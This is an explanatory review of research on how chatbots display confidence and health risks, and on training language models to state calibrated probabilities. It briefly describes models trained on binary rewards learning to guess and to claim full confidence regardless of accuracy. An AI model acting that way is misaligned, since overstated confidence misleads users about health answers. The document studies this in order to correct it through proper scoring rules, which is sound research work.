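The largest comparison of displays is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). Each of 5,151 US adults, all regular AI users, saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The chatbot gave either a right or a wrong answer about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

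The six displays were no indicator, a small high or low label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, and those icons combined with confident or doubtful wording.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63. This gap was only about a sixth of the typical spread in people's ratings (d = 0.16). Displaying high rather than low confidence had a similar effect, with average ratings of 3.77 and 3.62, and there was no sign that this effect differed between right and wrong answers.

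The displays had little chance of helping people spot errors, because the researchers showed high and low confidence on both right and wrong answers. If every right answer had come with high confidence and every wrong one with low confidence, the two effects together would have produced a gap of about 0.3 points, which is twice as large but still small.

Percentages got the lowest trust ratings, reliably below the small labels and the source icons, though only by about 0.13 to 0.16 of the typical spread. That lower trust may be deserved, so it doesn't make percentages the worst display. A figure of 85% makes it plain that the answer could be wrong, while "high confidence" leaves the size of the doubt vague. Most of the eight people the team interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but one said that for health, "I would want it to be 100%".

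People were more sceptical of the medical answers, whichever display they saw. When there was a confidence display, they rated these answers about 0.14 points less accurate than the others, and they seemed to doubt right and wrong medical answers equally. Each topic had only one question, so we can't tell whether people distrust medical answers in general or just found a drug dose hard to judge.

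After participants gave their ratings and learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust. However, a wrong answer given with high confidence reduced trust in the chatbot more than one given with low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that companies might prefer cautious labels for this reason. Such labels might protect a chatbot's reputation, but putting "low confidence" on many good answers would also lead people to reject them.

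### What people think "85% confident" means

The interviewees, who were between 16 and 29 years old, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. They understood confidence in several different ways. Suppose the reply made 20 separate claims:

| How a person reads "85% confident" | What it would mean for the reply |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is correct | There is a 15% chance that something in it is wrong |
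| The share of the answer that is accurate | 17 claims are right and 3 are wrong |
| The share that comes from the cited source | 17 claims come from the source, which may itself be wrong |
| The AI has already checked the answer | The user doesn't need to check it |

Several people moved between these readings during one interview. The most dangerous reading is probably that the AI has already checked its answer, because it gives people a reason not to check for themselves. One woman said that if the AI was very confident, she would assume it had "double-checked".

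To remove the confusion, a company has to explain that 85% is the chance of being correct and whether it applies to the whole reply or to each claim. If each of the 20 claims has an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.85 to the 20th power, or about 4%.

Warren and colleagues don't report anyone mistaking the percentage for the chance of getting the side effect, but eight interviews are too few to rule that out.

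The percentage may also be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models are, on average, more confident than they are accurate. Even when a label of 85% is accurate, users can't tell from it which 15 of every 100 such answers are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but, for this reason, didn't improve their decisions.

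### Confidence in each word or claim

One percentage may be too vague for a long answer, so a company could mark the doubtful parts instead. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared ways of doing this. They asked 192 people, nearly all with degrees, eight hard medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong.

One group saw no confidence information and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the answer's claims with a score for each. The last group saw the answer's words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about each one.

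| Display | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each claim | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading words made people about 6 points more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. A warning that lowers all trust equally has the opposite effect, but shading was just as little help in spotting errors. The differences in the share of correct final answers could all be due to chance.

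The diagram's main effect was to reduce checking. People who saw it opened links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no confidence information. Villavicencio and colleagues think people may have used the scores instead of checking elsewhere. Checking less didn't measurably reduce their accuracy, perhaps because the questions were hard to check. One participant who reported checking carefully still got only half of them right. But Kim and colleagues' participants without AI did well by searching, so a display that discourages checking could do harm where good information is easy to find.

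Better confidence scores might have produced better results, since the researchers deliberately used the models' uncorrected estimates. Bo and colleagues also point out that word shading shows a model's uncertainty about which word to use, not about the meaning. A model might assign similar probabilities to "rarely" and "seldom", and the word would turn red even though the choice makes no difference to a patient.

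In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search. Trust fell when low-confidence passages were highlighted in orange, and fell less when high-confidence passages were also highlighted in green. Trust also fell when the questions on healthcare and vaccines were analyzed separately. Villavicencio and colleagues may have found the opposite effect because they counted how often people's final answers matched the AI's, whereas Li and Aral asked participants to rate their trust.

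### Do sources help?

Unlike the other displays, sources give people something to check. But Li and Aral found that broken or invented links raised trust about as much as genuine ones. Links had no clear effect on trust for the healthcare and vaccine questions taken separately.

A source helps people judge an answer only if they read it. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 AI users, looking at sources was one of the most common ways to check an answer, while asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common. But people who look at a source may not read it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link for only about a third of the questions. One participant assumed the AI was right if a link's title matched its answer.

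### "AI can make mistakes"

The usual disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes," leaves out the base rate. It is true of a chatbot that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and of one that gets half of them wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably state how often a chatbot leads to harm, because people can ask it about anything. Their experiment therefore tested whether describing the risks in more detail would help.

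Of the 500 participants, 116 saw only the standard disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of LLMs with an example of a bad reply to a health question. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45), much larger than the effect of any display in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how LLMs work made no clear difference.

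The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. People who saw the cards rated their confidence at 3.85 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.97 for people who saw only the disclaimer, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, many participants wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

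People who knew more about AI became surer about when to rely on it after reading the cards, while trust fell more among those who knew less. The larger drop may be an improvement, since among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew little about AI trusted it most. People who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems became less sure when to rely on it. The cards also weakened people's preference for chatbots over ordinary web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

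We can't tell from these results whether the cards improved anyone's decisions. Participants reported how sure they felt, but they didn't have to accept or reject answers that the researchers had marked right or wrong, so the cards could have made people reject good and bad advice equally. Every group also saw a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard disclaimer has any effect.

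Bo and colleagues measured decisions, though not about health. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, both before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers tried to stop people from following bad advice by using a disclaimer, highlighting or a version that withheld the direct answer. These changes generally made people follow good advice less too. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance only on the logic questions, perhaps because people could check that advice by rereading the question but couldn't count the beans. A patient who has no medical training and doesn't look anything up also has little way to check an AI's advice.

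### What a perfect label would leave out

Even a label that was always right, green for true answers and red for false ones, would not show how common a side effect is. If a man reads that some people get muscle pain from a statin and the label is green, he can trust the statement. But the label would be green whether the drug affected a handful of people or nearly everyone who took it.

Confidence labels could favour vague answers. "Some people get muscle pain" is almost certain to be true. An answer that gave the trial figures for the drug and the placebo would be much more useful, but it could be wrong in more ways, so an accurate label should show less confidence in it. Someone who chose between the two by their labels would pick the one without the base rate. A company could make its chatbot show higher confidence by leaving out the numbers.

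## Which ways of presenting a health risk help people use it?

People judge the chance of a side effect more accurately when they get a number instead of a word like "common". The most useful answer gives the number of people affected with and without the drug, out of the same total and over a stated period. Researchers know much more about how presentation affects people's perception of a risk than about whether it improves their decisions.

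### Words against numbers

In a randomised trial at heart rehabilitation clinics in two Leeds hospitals, 120 patients taking statins (simvastatin or atorvastatin) after a heart attack or heart surgery read about one of two side effects, constipation or pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Of those who read about constipation, half saw the word "common" and half saw "2.5%". Patients who saw "common" put their chance of getting the side effect at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who saw the number. For pancreatitis, the averages were 18.0% for patients who saw "rare" and 2.1% for those who saw a number. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* repeats these figures.

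The researchers didn't conceal which version the next patient would get. This can bias who ends up in each group, but it is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

Even the people who saw "2.5%" gave an average answer more than three times too high. A few very high answers could have caused this even if most people understood the number. If 27 of 30 people answered 2.5% and the other three answered 60%, the average would be 8.25%.

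Other experiments found the same gap between words and numbers. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reports four studies with more than 750 people, in which the European Union's terms led to "gross overestimation of risk". In *Words or numbers?* (2014), Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues pooled ten trials and also found that common verbal terms made people overestimate the risk of side effects. People also barely distinguish some of the terms. On European labels, only "very common" means that a side effect affects more than 1 person in 10. In a survey of 1,003 English adults, 84% thought a "very common" mild side effect was that frequent, and 81% thought a "common" one was.

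Many leaflets describe a risk with both a word and a number. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only "very common" put the chance of a side effect at 75% on average, while those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" put it at 54%. The number helped, but the second group's average was still well above 40%, perhaps because the word raised their estimates. In a trial with 339 people, adding a word to a numerical range raised estimates for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel that the researchers asked about, although only four of the differences were statistically significant. A chatbot that already has the number should probably leave the word out.

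People need numbers for a medicine's benefits as well as its risks. Blalock, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, found that people were less willing to take a medicine when its side effects were described in words rather than numbers, and more willing when its benefits were. A chatbot that gave a figure for the heart attacks a statin prevents but said only that "some people" get muscle pain would probably put people off the drug. One that gave a figure for the muscle pain but described the benefit only in words would make the drug look too good.

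### What the reviews found

The largest survey of this research, the Making Numbers Meaningful project, collected 316 articles published up to 2020 on communicating health probabilities to people without medical training. Parts 1 and 2 of *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) cover single probabilities, such as the chance of a side effect. Parts 1 and 2 of *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cover differences, such as how much a drug changes the chance of a side effect.

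| Presentation | Effect on readers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| European terms such as "common" instead of the matching numbers | The risk seems higher | Strong |
| "1 in 10" instead of "10 in 100" | The risk seems higher | Strong |
| A relative change instead of an absolute one | People are readier to act | Strong |
| Counts per 100 or 1,000 instead of "1 in 40" | Differences are easier to calculate | Strong |
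| A graphic added to the numbers | Differences are easier to calculate | Strong |
| A range instead of a single figure | Unclear | Insufficient |

The grade "strong" means that at least two credible findings, usually more, mostly agree. It doesn't mean the effect is large. For the "1 in 10" format, 16 findings showed the effect and six did not.

Only two of these rows concern whether people can work with the numbers. The others mostly concern how large a risk seems or what people intend to do. A display that makes a risk seem smaller is an improvement only if people were overestimating it. For the outcomes closest to understanding, such as remembering a figure, most of the evidence was weak or insufficient. Few studies followed people long enough to see what they did.

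*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two randomised trials using summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The way the summaries presented numbers made no apparent difference to how well students and members of the public understood them.

### Absolute and relative risk

Benda and colleagues give the example of a risk that rises from 3% to 4.5%. There are two ways to describe the change:

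absolute increase = 4.5% − 3% = 1.5 percentage points, or 15 more people in every 1,000

relative increase = (4.5% − 3%) ÷ 3% = 50%

A rise from 0.03% to 0.045% is also a 50% increase, but it affects only 15 more people in every 100,000. The relative figure leaves out the base rate, so a reader can't use it to tell these two cases apart.

A relative reduction in risk is also more persuasive than the risks before and after, or the difference between them. In 14 of 17 findings, people were more inclined to act when they saw the relative reduction, and the other three showed no clear effect. Someone who wants patients to accept a treatment therefore has a reason to say that it "halves the risk", even if the risk falls from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

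### Out of how many, and over how long?

Health risks are easier to compare when they have the same denominator. Suppose one drug gives 1 in 25 people a headache and another gives 1 in 40. The second drug is less likely to cause a headache, even though 40 is larger than 25. With a common denominator, the first drug gives 40 of every 1,000 people a headache and the second gives 25, a difference of 15. Both of the project's reviews of calculation support writing risks this way.

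The best format depends partly on what the reader has to do with the figure. Percentages, which share a common denominator, may be better for looking something up. In one large study that Benda and colleagues describe, people answered questions about a table of drug facts more accurately when it used percentages than when it used counts or both.

A statement of risk should also give a time period and a reference group, the people the risk applies to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids, compares "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" with a statement that every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes. (Pre-diabetes means blood sugar that is high, but not high enough to count as diabetes.) A reader with normal blood sugar could wrongly apply the first version to herself. If the yearly risk stayed at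 10%, the chance of developing diabetes within five years would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so a reader who took 10% as the five-year risk would greatly underestimate it.

Even tools designed to help patients choose between treatments often leave out the time period a risk covers. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 of these tools, known as decision aids. Of these, 143 stated the reference group and 123 used a consistent denominator for their counts, but only 68 gave the time frame. In 49, at least one section described risks in words alone.

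### Icon arrays

An icon array shows the denominator if it includes the people who aren't affected as well as those who are. For a 4% risk, that means 4 coloured figures among 96 plain ones. Some graphics show only the 4 people affected, and Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that this makes a risk seem larger. A reader who sees only those four figures also can't tell whether the risk is 4 in 100 or 4 in 1,000.

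*How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* (Tiede and Gaissmaier, 2023) cites earlier research that found people understand benefits and risks better from icon arrays and similar graphics than from numbers. Replacing a number with a full array tends to make the risk seem smaller. But adding an array to a count such as "4 in 100" hardly changes how large the risk seems, so the array's main use there may be to help people compare and calculate.

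A chatbot could also produce a moving or clickable graphic, but there is little reason to think this would help. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found only 24 studies of such graphics among 181 studies of health-risk pictures. Some graphics showed patients one at a time, a few of whom had the disease, so that viewers could experience the probability instead of reading it. Others scattered coloured figures at random to show that nobody can predict who will fall ill. Neither kind had a clear advantage over a still picture, and in one study people did worse with the moving version.

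### When the number is uncertain

Suppose a trial finds that a drug gives 50 in 1,000 people a rash, but the true figure could plausibly be between 30 and 70. That range, or margin of error, covers only the uncertainty from studying a limited number of people. If the patients knew they were taking the drug and looked harder for rashes, the true figure could lie outside the range. Researchers therefore also grade the evidence as a whole, from very low to high certainty.

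Readers easily confuse uncertainty about an estimate with uncertainty about the evidence as a whole. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports randomised experiments in which people read about a trial of wearing glasses as a public health measure. A plain-language statement about the certainty of the evidence helped people understand it, though most still misjudged how sure they could be. A margin of error helped a minority understand how uncertain the estimated effect of the glasses was, but it also made the evidence as a whole seem less certain, which worsened people's understanding of it.

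The effect of ranges on perceived risk is unclear. Ancker and colleagues found that in five of twelve comparisons, people thought a risk was higher or worried more when they saw the uncertainty. In the other seven, there was no difference. Only five findings dealt with trust. In one, a wide range made the information seem less credible, but a narrow one didn't. A fall in trust is a poor reason to hide the range, because it is sensible to trust a vague estimate less.

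Even less is known about how people with low numeracy, who find numbers hard to use, respond to ranges. Research on other displays suggests keeping them simple. In one experiment, adding a second icon array showing the average person's risk didn't help people tell different risks apart, and may have made it harder for those with low numeracy. But in another experiment, showing the chances of other events for comparison helped less numerate readers distinguish between risks.

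*Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* looked at health literacy, the ability to find and use health information, among women making an imagined choice about breast cancer treatment. Women with low health literacy reported more negative feelings than the others. Women who saw no probabilities rated the risk of hormone treatment at 7.3 on average, compared with 6.4 for those who saw them in a graphic without an explanation. Neither the format nor health literacy clearly affected which treatment the women chose.

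### One answer in four versions

The man with the statin asked whether it was safe, and the chatbot told him that some people get muscle pain. Using the blinded trials that Reith and colleagues pooled, we can rewrite that answer in four ways:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Words | Some people get muscle pain on a statin, but most do not. |
| Relative risk | Statins raise the risk of muscle pain or weakness by about 2%. |
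| Absolute risk with a comparison group | Over about four years, 271 of every 1,000 people on a statin had muscle pain or weakness. So did 266 of every 1,000 people on a dummy pill. |
| Icon array with an evidence grade | Of 200 people who take a statin for about four years, 53 have muscle pain or weakness that they would have had anyway (●), 1 more has it because of the statin (▲) and 146 do not have it (○). Certainty of the evidence: high. |

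```
●●●●● ●●●●● ●●●●● ●●●●●
●●●●● ●●●●● ●●●●● ●●●●●
●●●●● ●●●●● ●●●▲○ ○○○○○
○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
```

He can infer from the words only that fewer than half of people on a statin get muscle pain. He can't tell whether the drug causes any of it.

He can see from the relative risk (27.1 ÷ 26.6 = 1.02) that the drug makes little difference, but not how common sore muscles are. He could also misread the 2% increase as 2 extra people in every 100, and so expect 20 extra cases per 1,000 instead of 5. A relative risk can therefore make a harm look larger than it is, even when the percentage is small.

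With the absolute risks, he can work out the 5 extra cases himself. He can also see that if his legs get sore, the statin is probably not the reason, since only about 5 of the 271 people with symptoms had them because of the drug. He needs the comparison group to do either. If the chatbot had said only that 271 of every 1,000 people on a statin had muscle pain or weakness, he might have concluded that the drug harms more than a quarter of those who take it, and the number, though accurate, would have misled him more than "some people" did.

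The four-year figure also doesn't show that the extra cases came in the first year. A first-year figure would be more useful to a man who has just started taking the tablets.

The icon array gives nearly the same information as the two absolute risks, but he doesn't have to do the subtraction. It needs 200 figures because in a grid of 100, both groups would round to 27 and the difference would disappear. Showing the extra case in the same grid as the others also avoids a second array, which may confuse less numerate readers. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less about side effects when they see the usual risk plus the extra cases instead of two separate totals. For statins, less worry would probably match the actual risk better.

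He can use the grade to judge how far to trust the figures, but it doesn't measure the chatbot's confidence in its answer. The evidence could be excellent and the chatbot could still copy it wrongly. "High" is only an example here. A real answer should take the grade from a published assessment instead of letting the chatbot choose one.

An answer's wording may even affect how people feel while taking the drug. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment in which everyone took a placebo. Of those who read the standard description of side effects, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a positively framed version. The chatbot could therefore add that 729 of every 1,000 people on a statin reported no muscle pain or weakness. This is another way of saying that 271 did, so it hides nothing as long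 as the chatbot gives both figures.

### Better estimates and better-liked answers

People usually prefer numbers, alone or with words, to words alone. This was true in eight of the 13 findings that Ancker and colleagues summarise. Two findings showed the opposite and three showed no difference.

The displays people like don't always help them. In one experiment that Ancker and colleagues describe, people rated animated icon arrays more highly than still ones but were no better at calculating with them. In another, people who used a website to draw a graph of the risks were worse at picking the best treatment. A company that chose its chatbot's displays by users' ratings could easily pick one that users like but that doesn't help them understand the risk.

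*Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* (Caton, Aird and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of a decision aid called iChoose Kidney in 470 patients. Patients who used the aid learned more about their absolute and relative risks of dying than those who received standard education. There was no measurable difference between the groups in which treatment they preferred or how torn they felt about the decision. The aid may still have been worthwhile, because a patient can learn the true risk and sensibly stay with the same choice.

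We can't assume that result holds for chatbots. The developers of a decision aid can check its figures and graphics before any patient sees them, while a chatbot may have to find the right figures for each question and keep the same denominator from one reply to the next. Rebitschek and colleagues' scores don't show whether the result holds either, because they rate chatbots' answers about screening and not what readers understood from them. To find out whether a chatbot's icon array helped the man with the statin, researchers would have to ask him how many people in 1,000 get sore muscles because of the drug, and ask separately whether he liked the answer.

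## Can AI models be built to state calibrated probabilities?

An icon array can help the man with the statin only if the number it shows is right. Researchers have trained models to state much better calibrated confidence in their answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy. This training doesn't teach a model how likely a side effect or a disease is, so it is safer to take those figures from patient data and do the calculation outside the language model.

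### Why a model learns to guess

Developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a lucky guess then scores the same as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing a disease correctly, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores none. The score also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so the model loses no points by always claiming to be 100% sure.

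The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model got 63.0% right and had an expected calibration error of 0.37. It would have had the same error if it had always stated 100% confidence, because 37% of its answers were wrong. On six other sets of questions, training hardly changed the model's accuracy but raised its calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

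### How the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score penalises a stated confidence by the square of its distance from what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 100%, the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the average penalty is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If it states 70%, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Stating 50% or 90% gives an average of 0.25.

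The same holds for any probability. If p is the true chance that the answer is right and q is the stated confidence, then

average penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last part doesn't depend on the probability the model gives. The part before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so giving the honest probability always results in the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

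Squaring the distance is essential because the plain distance would reward exaggeration. If an answer had a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% would bring an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 100% would bring only 0.30. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a recent proposal based on the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and notes that it is not a proper scoring rule. Even a proper rule only provides the right incentive, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that somebody still has to check the trained model's calibration on new questions.

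### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

A model trained on the Brier score alone could avoid every penalty by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore kept the point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from it. A model that states its true chance p then earns, on average,

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The average score rises with p, the chance that the answer is right, so a model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance honestly. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average, while a deliberately wrong one scores 0.

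Some proper scoring rules would fail here. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a model accurately reported that its answer had a 50% chance of being right, it would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose with 0% confidence, which would score 0.

The team called its method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) and used 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information to justify high confidence. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then gave a confidence level.

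The calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts in the same way, its error fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

Later tests found a higher cost. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared the two kinds of training on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters:

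| Test | Right, ordinary training | Right, RLCR | Calibration error, ordinary training | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Original study, six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Original study, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Later study, mathematics, Qwen | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Later study, mathematics, Llama | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

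Llama lost 7 points of accuracy for a modest gain in calibration, which would be a bad trade-off for a health chatbot. This loss is consistent with the p² result, which describes the best possible behaviour, not what training achieves. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also found a noticeable drop in accuracy on a mathematics competition, and suggests that pushing a model towards cautious confidence weakens the signal that teaches it to reason correctly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes that paper's remedy as training the words of the reasoning and the words of the confidence statement separately.

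Lee and Lee had the model state one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. They penalised any gap between the two when the answer was right, and added a penalty for confidence in the reasoning when the answer was wrong. This brought Llama's accuracy back up to 56.7% and lowered its calibration error to 0.25.

With the extra penalties, a model no longer scores best by stating its actual chance of being right. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would score best by stating about 58%. This push towards caution probably helps a model that starts out overconfident, but it could make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

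### Longer answers and hedged wording

RLCR attaches one number to one short answer. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already addressed longer texts. It defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B to express calibrated confidence in two steps. In the first, Llama wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band as the answer to a music question, the summary would express about 90% confidence in it. The researchers then trained Llama to write such summaries directly. In the second step, a program standing in for a reader used each paragraph Llama wrote to assign probabilities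 to possible answers, and Llama received a higher reward when the right answer got a higher probability.

Readers of the resulting paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts, with similar or better accuracy, than readers of text from a model trained only to be factual. This held for both human and simulated readers on the trivia questions used for training. It also held on biomedical questions, but only simulated readers were tested on those. All readers were told to ignore what they already knew, which patients don't do.

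The model also wrote more accurate biographies than the one trained for factuality, though neither had been trained to write them. Band and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the model making vaguer claims, so its training could favour vague health answers, as confidence labels could.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had the more limited goal of making a model's wording match how consistently it gave the same answer. The model answered each question ten times, and for each answer the researchers calculated the share of the other answers that didn't contradict it. A share between 55% and 70% became "likely", one between 80% and 90% became "very likely", and anything above 90% became "certain". They then trained the model on its own answers with these words added, so they didn't need to know which answers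 were right.

Their measure of faithfulness is 1 when the wording matches the consistency perfectly and about 0.5 when the two are unrelated. For OLMo2 13B, an open model, training raised the score from 0.52 to 0.78 on difficult general-knowledge questions. Asking the untrained model to express its uncertainty raised it to 0.58. Accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on those questions and by 0.4 and 3.3 points on two other sets.

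After this training, the model labelled about a third of its answers to the difficult questions "impossible", so it was offering answers and ruling them out at the same time. A worse problem for medicine is that the training would lead a model to begin a mistake it makes consistently, such as GPT-4's about the urinary infection, with "It is certain that...".

Hedges like these can also be ambiguous in a health answer. If a chatbot writes "It is unlikely that this drug will give you a rash", the reader can't tell whether "unlikely" means that few people get a rash or that the model kept changing its answer.

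### A test on chest X-rays

In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) used calibration training to teach MedGemma, an open medical model that writes reports on chest X-rays, to state its confidence from 0 to 10. They trained with the logarithmic score, but trained only the confidence figures, not the reports, so the model couldn't gain by writing a bad report on purpose.

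When the model gave one confidence figure for the whole report, training reduced its calibration error from 0.642 to 0.106. When it gave a figure for every sentence, the error fell from 0.438 to 0.239. The report-level training also reduced the error from 0.310 to 0.034 on a second collection of X-rays that the model had not trained on. Three raters then judged 50 reports. The trained model's confidence matched their ratings more closely than the untrained model's did, but the correlation was only 0.27.

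The sentence scores would be most useful to a doctor deciding what to check, and they remained weak:

| Sentences kept | Number | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42% |
| Confidence of 6 or more | 4,634 | 47% |
| Confidence of 8 or more | 2,106 | 56% |
| Confidence of 10 | 53 | 64% |

Sentences with higher confidence scores were better, so the scores could help a doctor choose which sentences to check first. But more than a third of the sentences given full confidence had no support in the radiologist's report. Calibration training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy without reducing the number of mistakes it makes.

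Most of this work comes from university groups using small open models. It shows what training can do, but the companies behind popular chatbots may not train their models this way.

### Why this training leaves out the chance of illness

These methods match a model's stated confidence to how often its answers are right, or to how consistent they are. They therefore improve the model's stated confidence in its answers, not its estimates of how likely an outcome is.

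The Brier score could also be used to train a model to predict what happens to patients. A model given no other information about the people on a statin in the blinded trials would score best by giving each one a 27.1% chance of muscle symptoms. That forecast would be calibrated, but without the placebo figure it wouldn't show how much the drug adds to the risk. Nobody can observe whether the drug caused a particular person's soreness, so scoring forecasts against patients' outcomes can't teach a model the extra risk from the drug. That figure has to come from a comparison like the one in the trials.

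A developer can instead leave the probability to something other than the language model:

| Approach | What the language model does | Where the probability comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a published figure | Finds a study that fits the question and reports its result | Patients counted in the study |
| Call a risk calculator | Asks for age, blood pressure and other facts, and enters them | A formula that researchers have checked against real patients |
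| Apply Bayes' rule in a separate program | Turns the patient's words into a list of symptoms or test results | Stored figures for how common each disease and symptom is |

The first approach suits the statin question, and the second suits questions such as a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack. In both cases, the chatbot should show the number itself, because Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models can describe it in the wrong words.

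### MoBayes: Bayes' rule outside the language model

*MoBayes* describes a detailed example of the third approach. Its main version stores figures for 49 diseases and 314 symptoms and other patient facts, drawn from about a million artificial patient records. It works in five steps:

1. The language model reads the patient's first complaint and turns it into a list of symptoms.
2. A separate program starts with how common each disease is and updates every disease's probability using Bayes' rule.
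3. The program picks the question that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, and the language model phrases it.
4. The language model classifies the reply and records how definite it was, and the program updates the probabilities again.
5. Once the patient has answered a minimum number of questions, the program names a disease if its probability is above a set threshold. If none gets there before the questions run out, it declines to give a diagnosis.

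The language model never sees the probabilities, so it can't alter them to suit the conversation.

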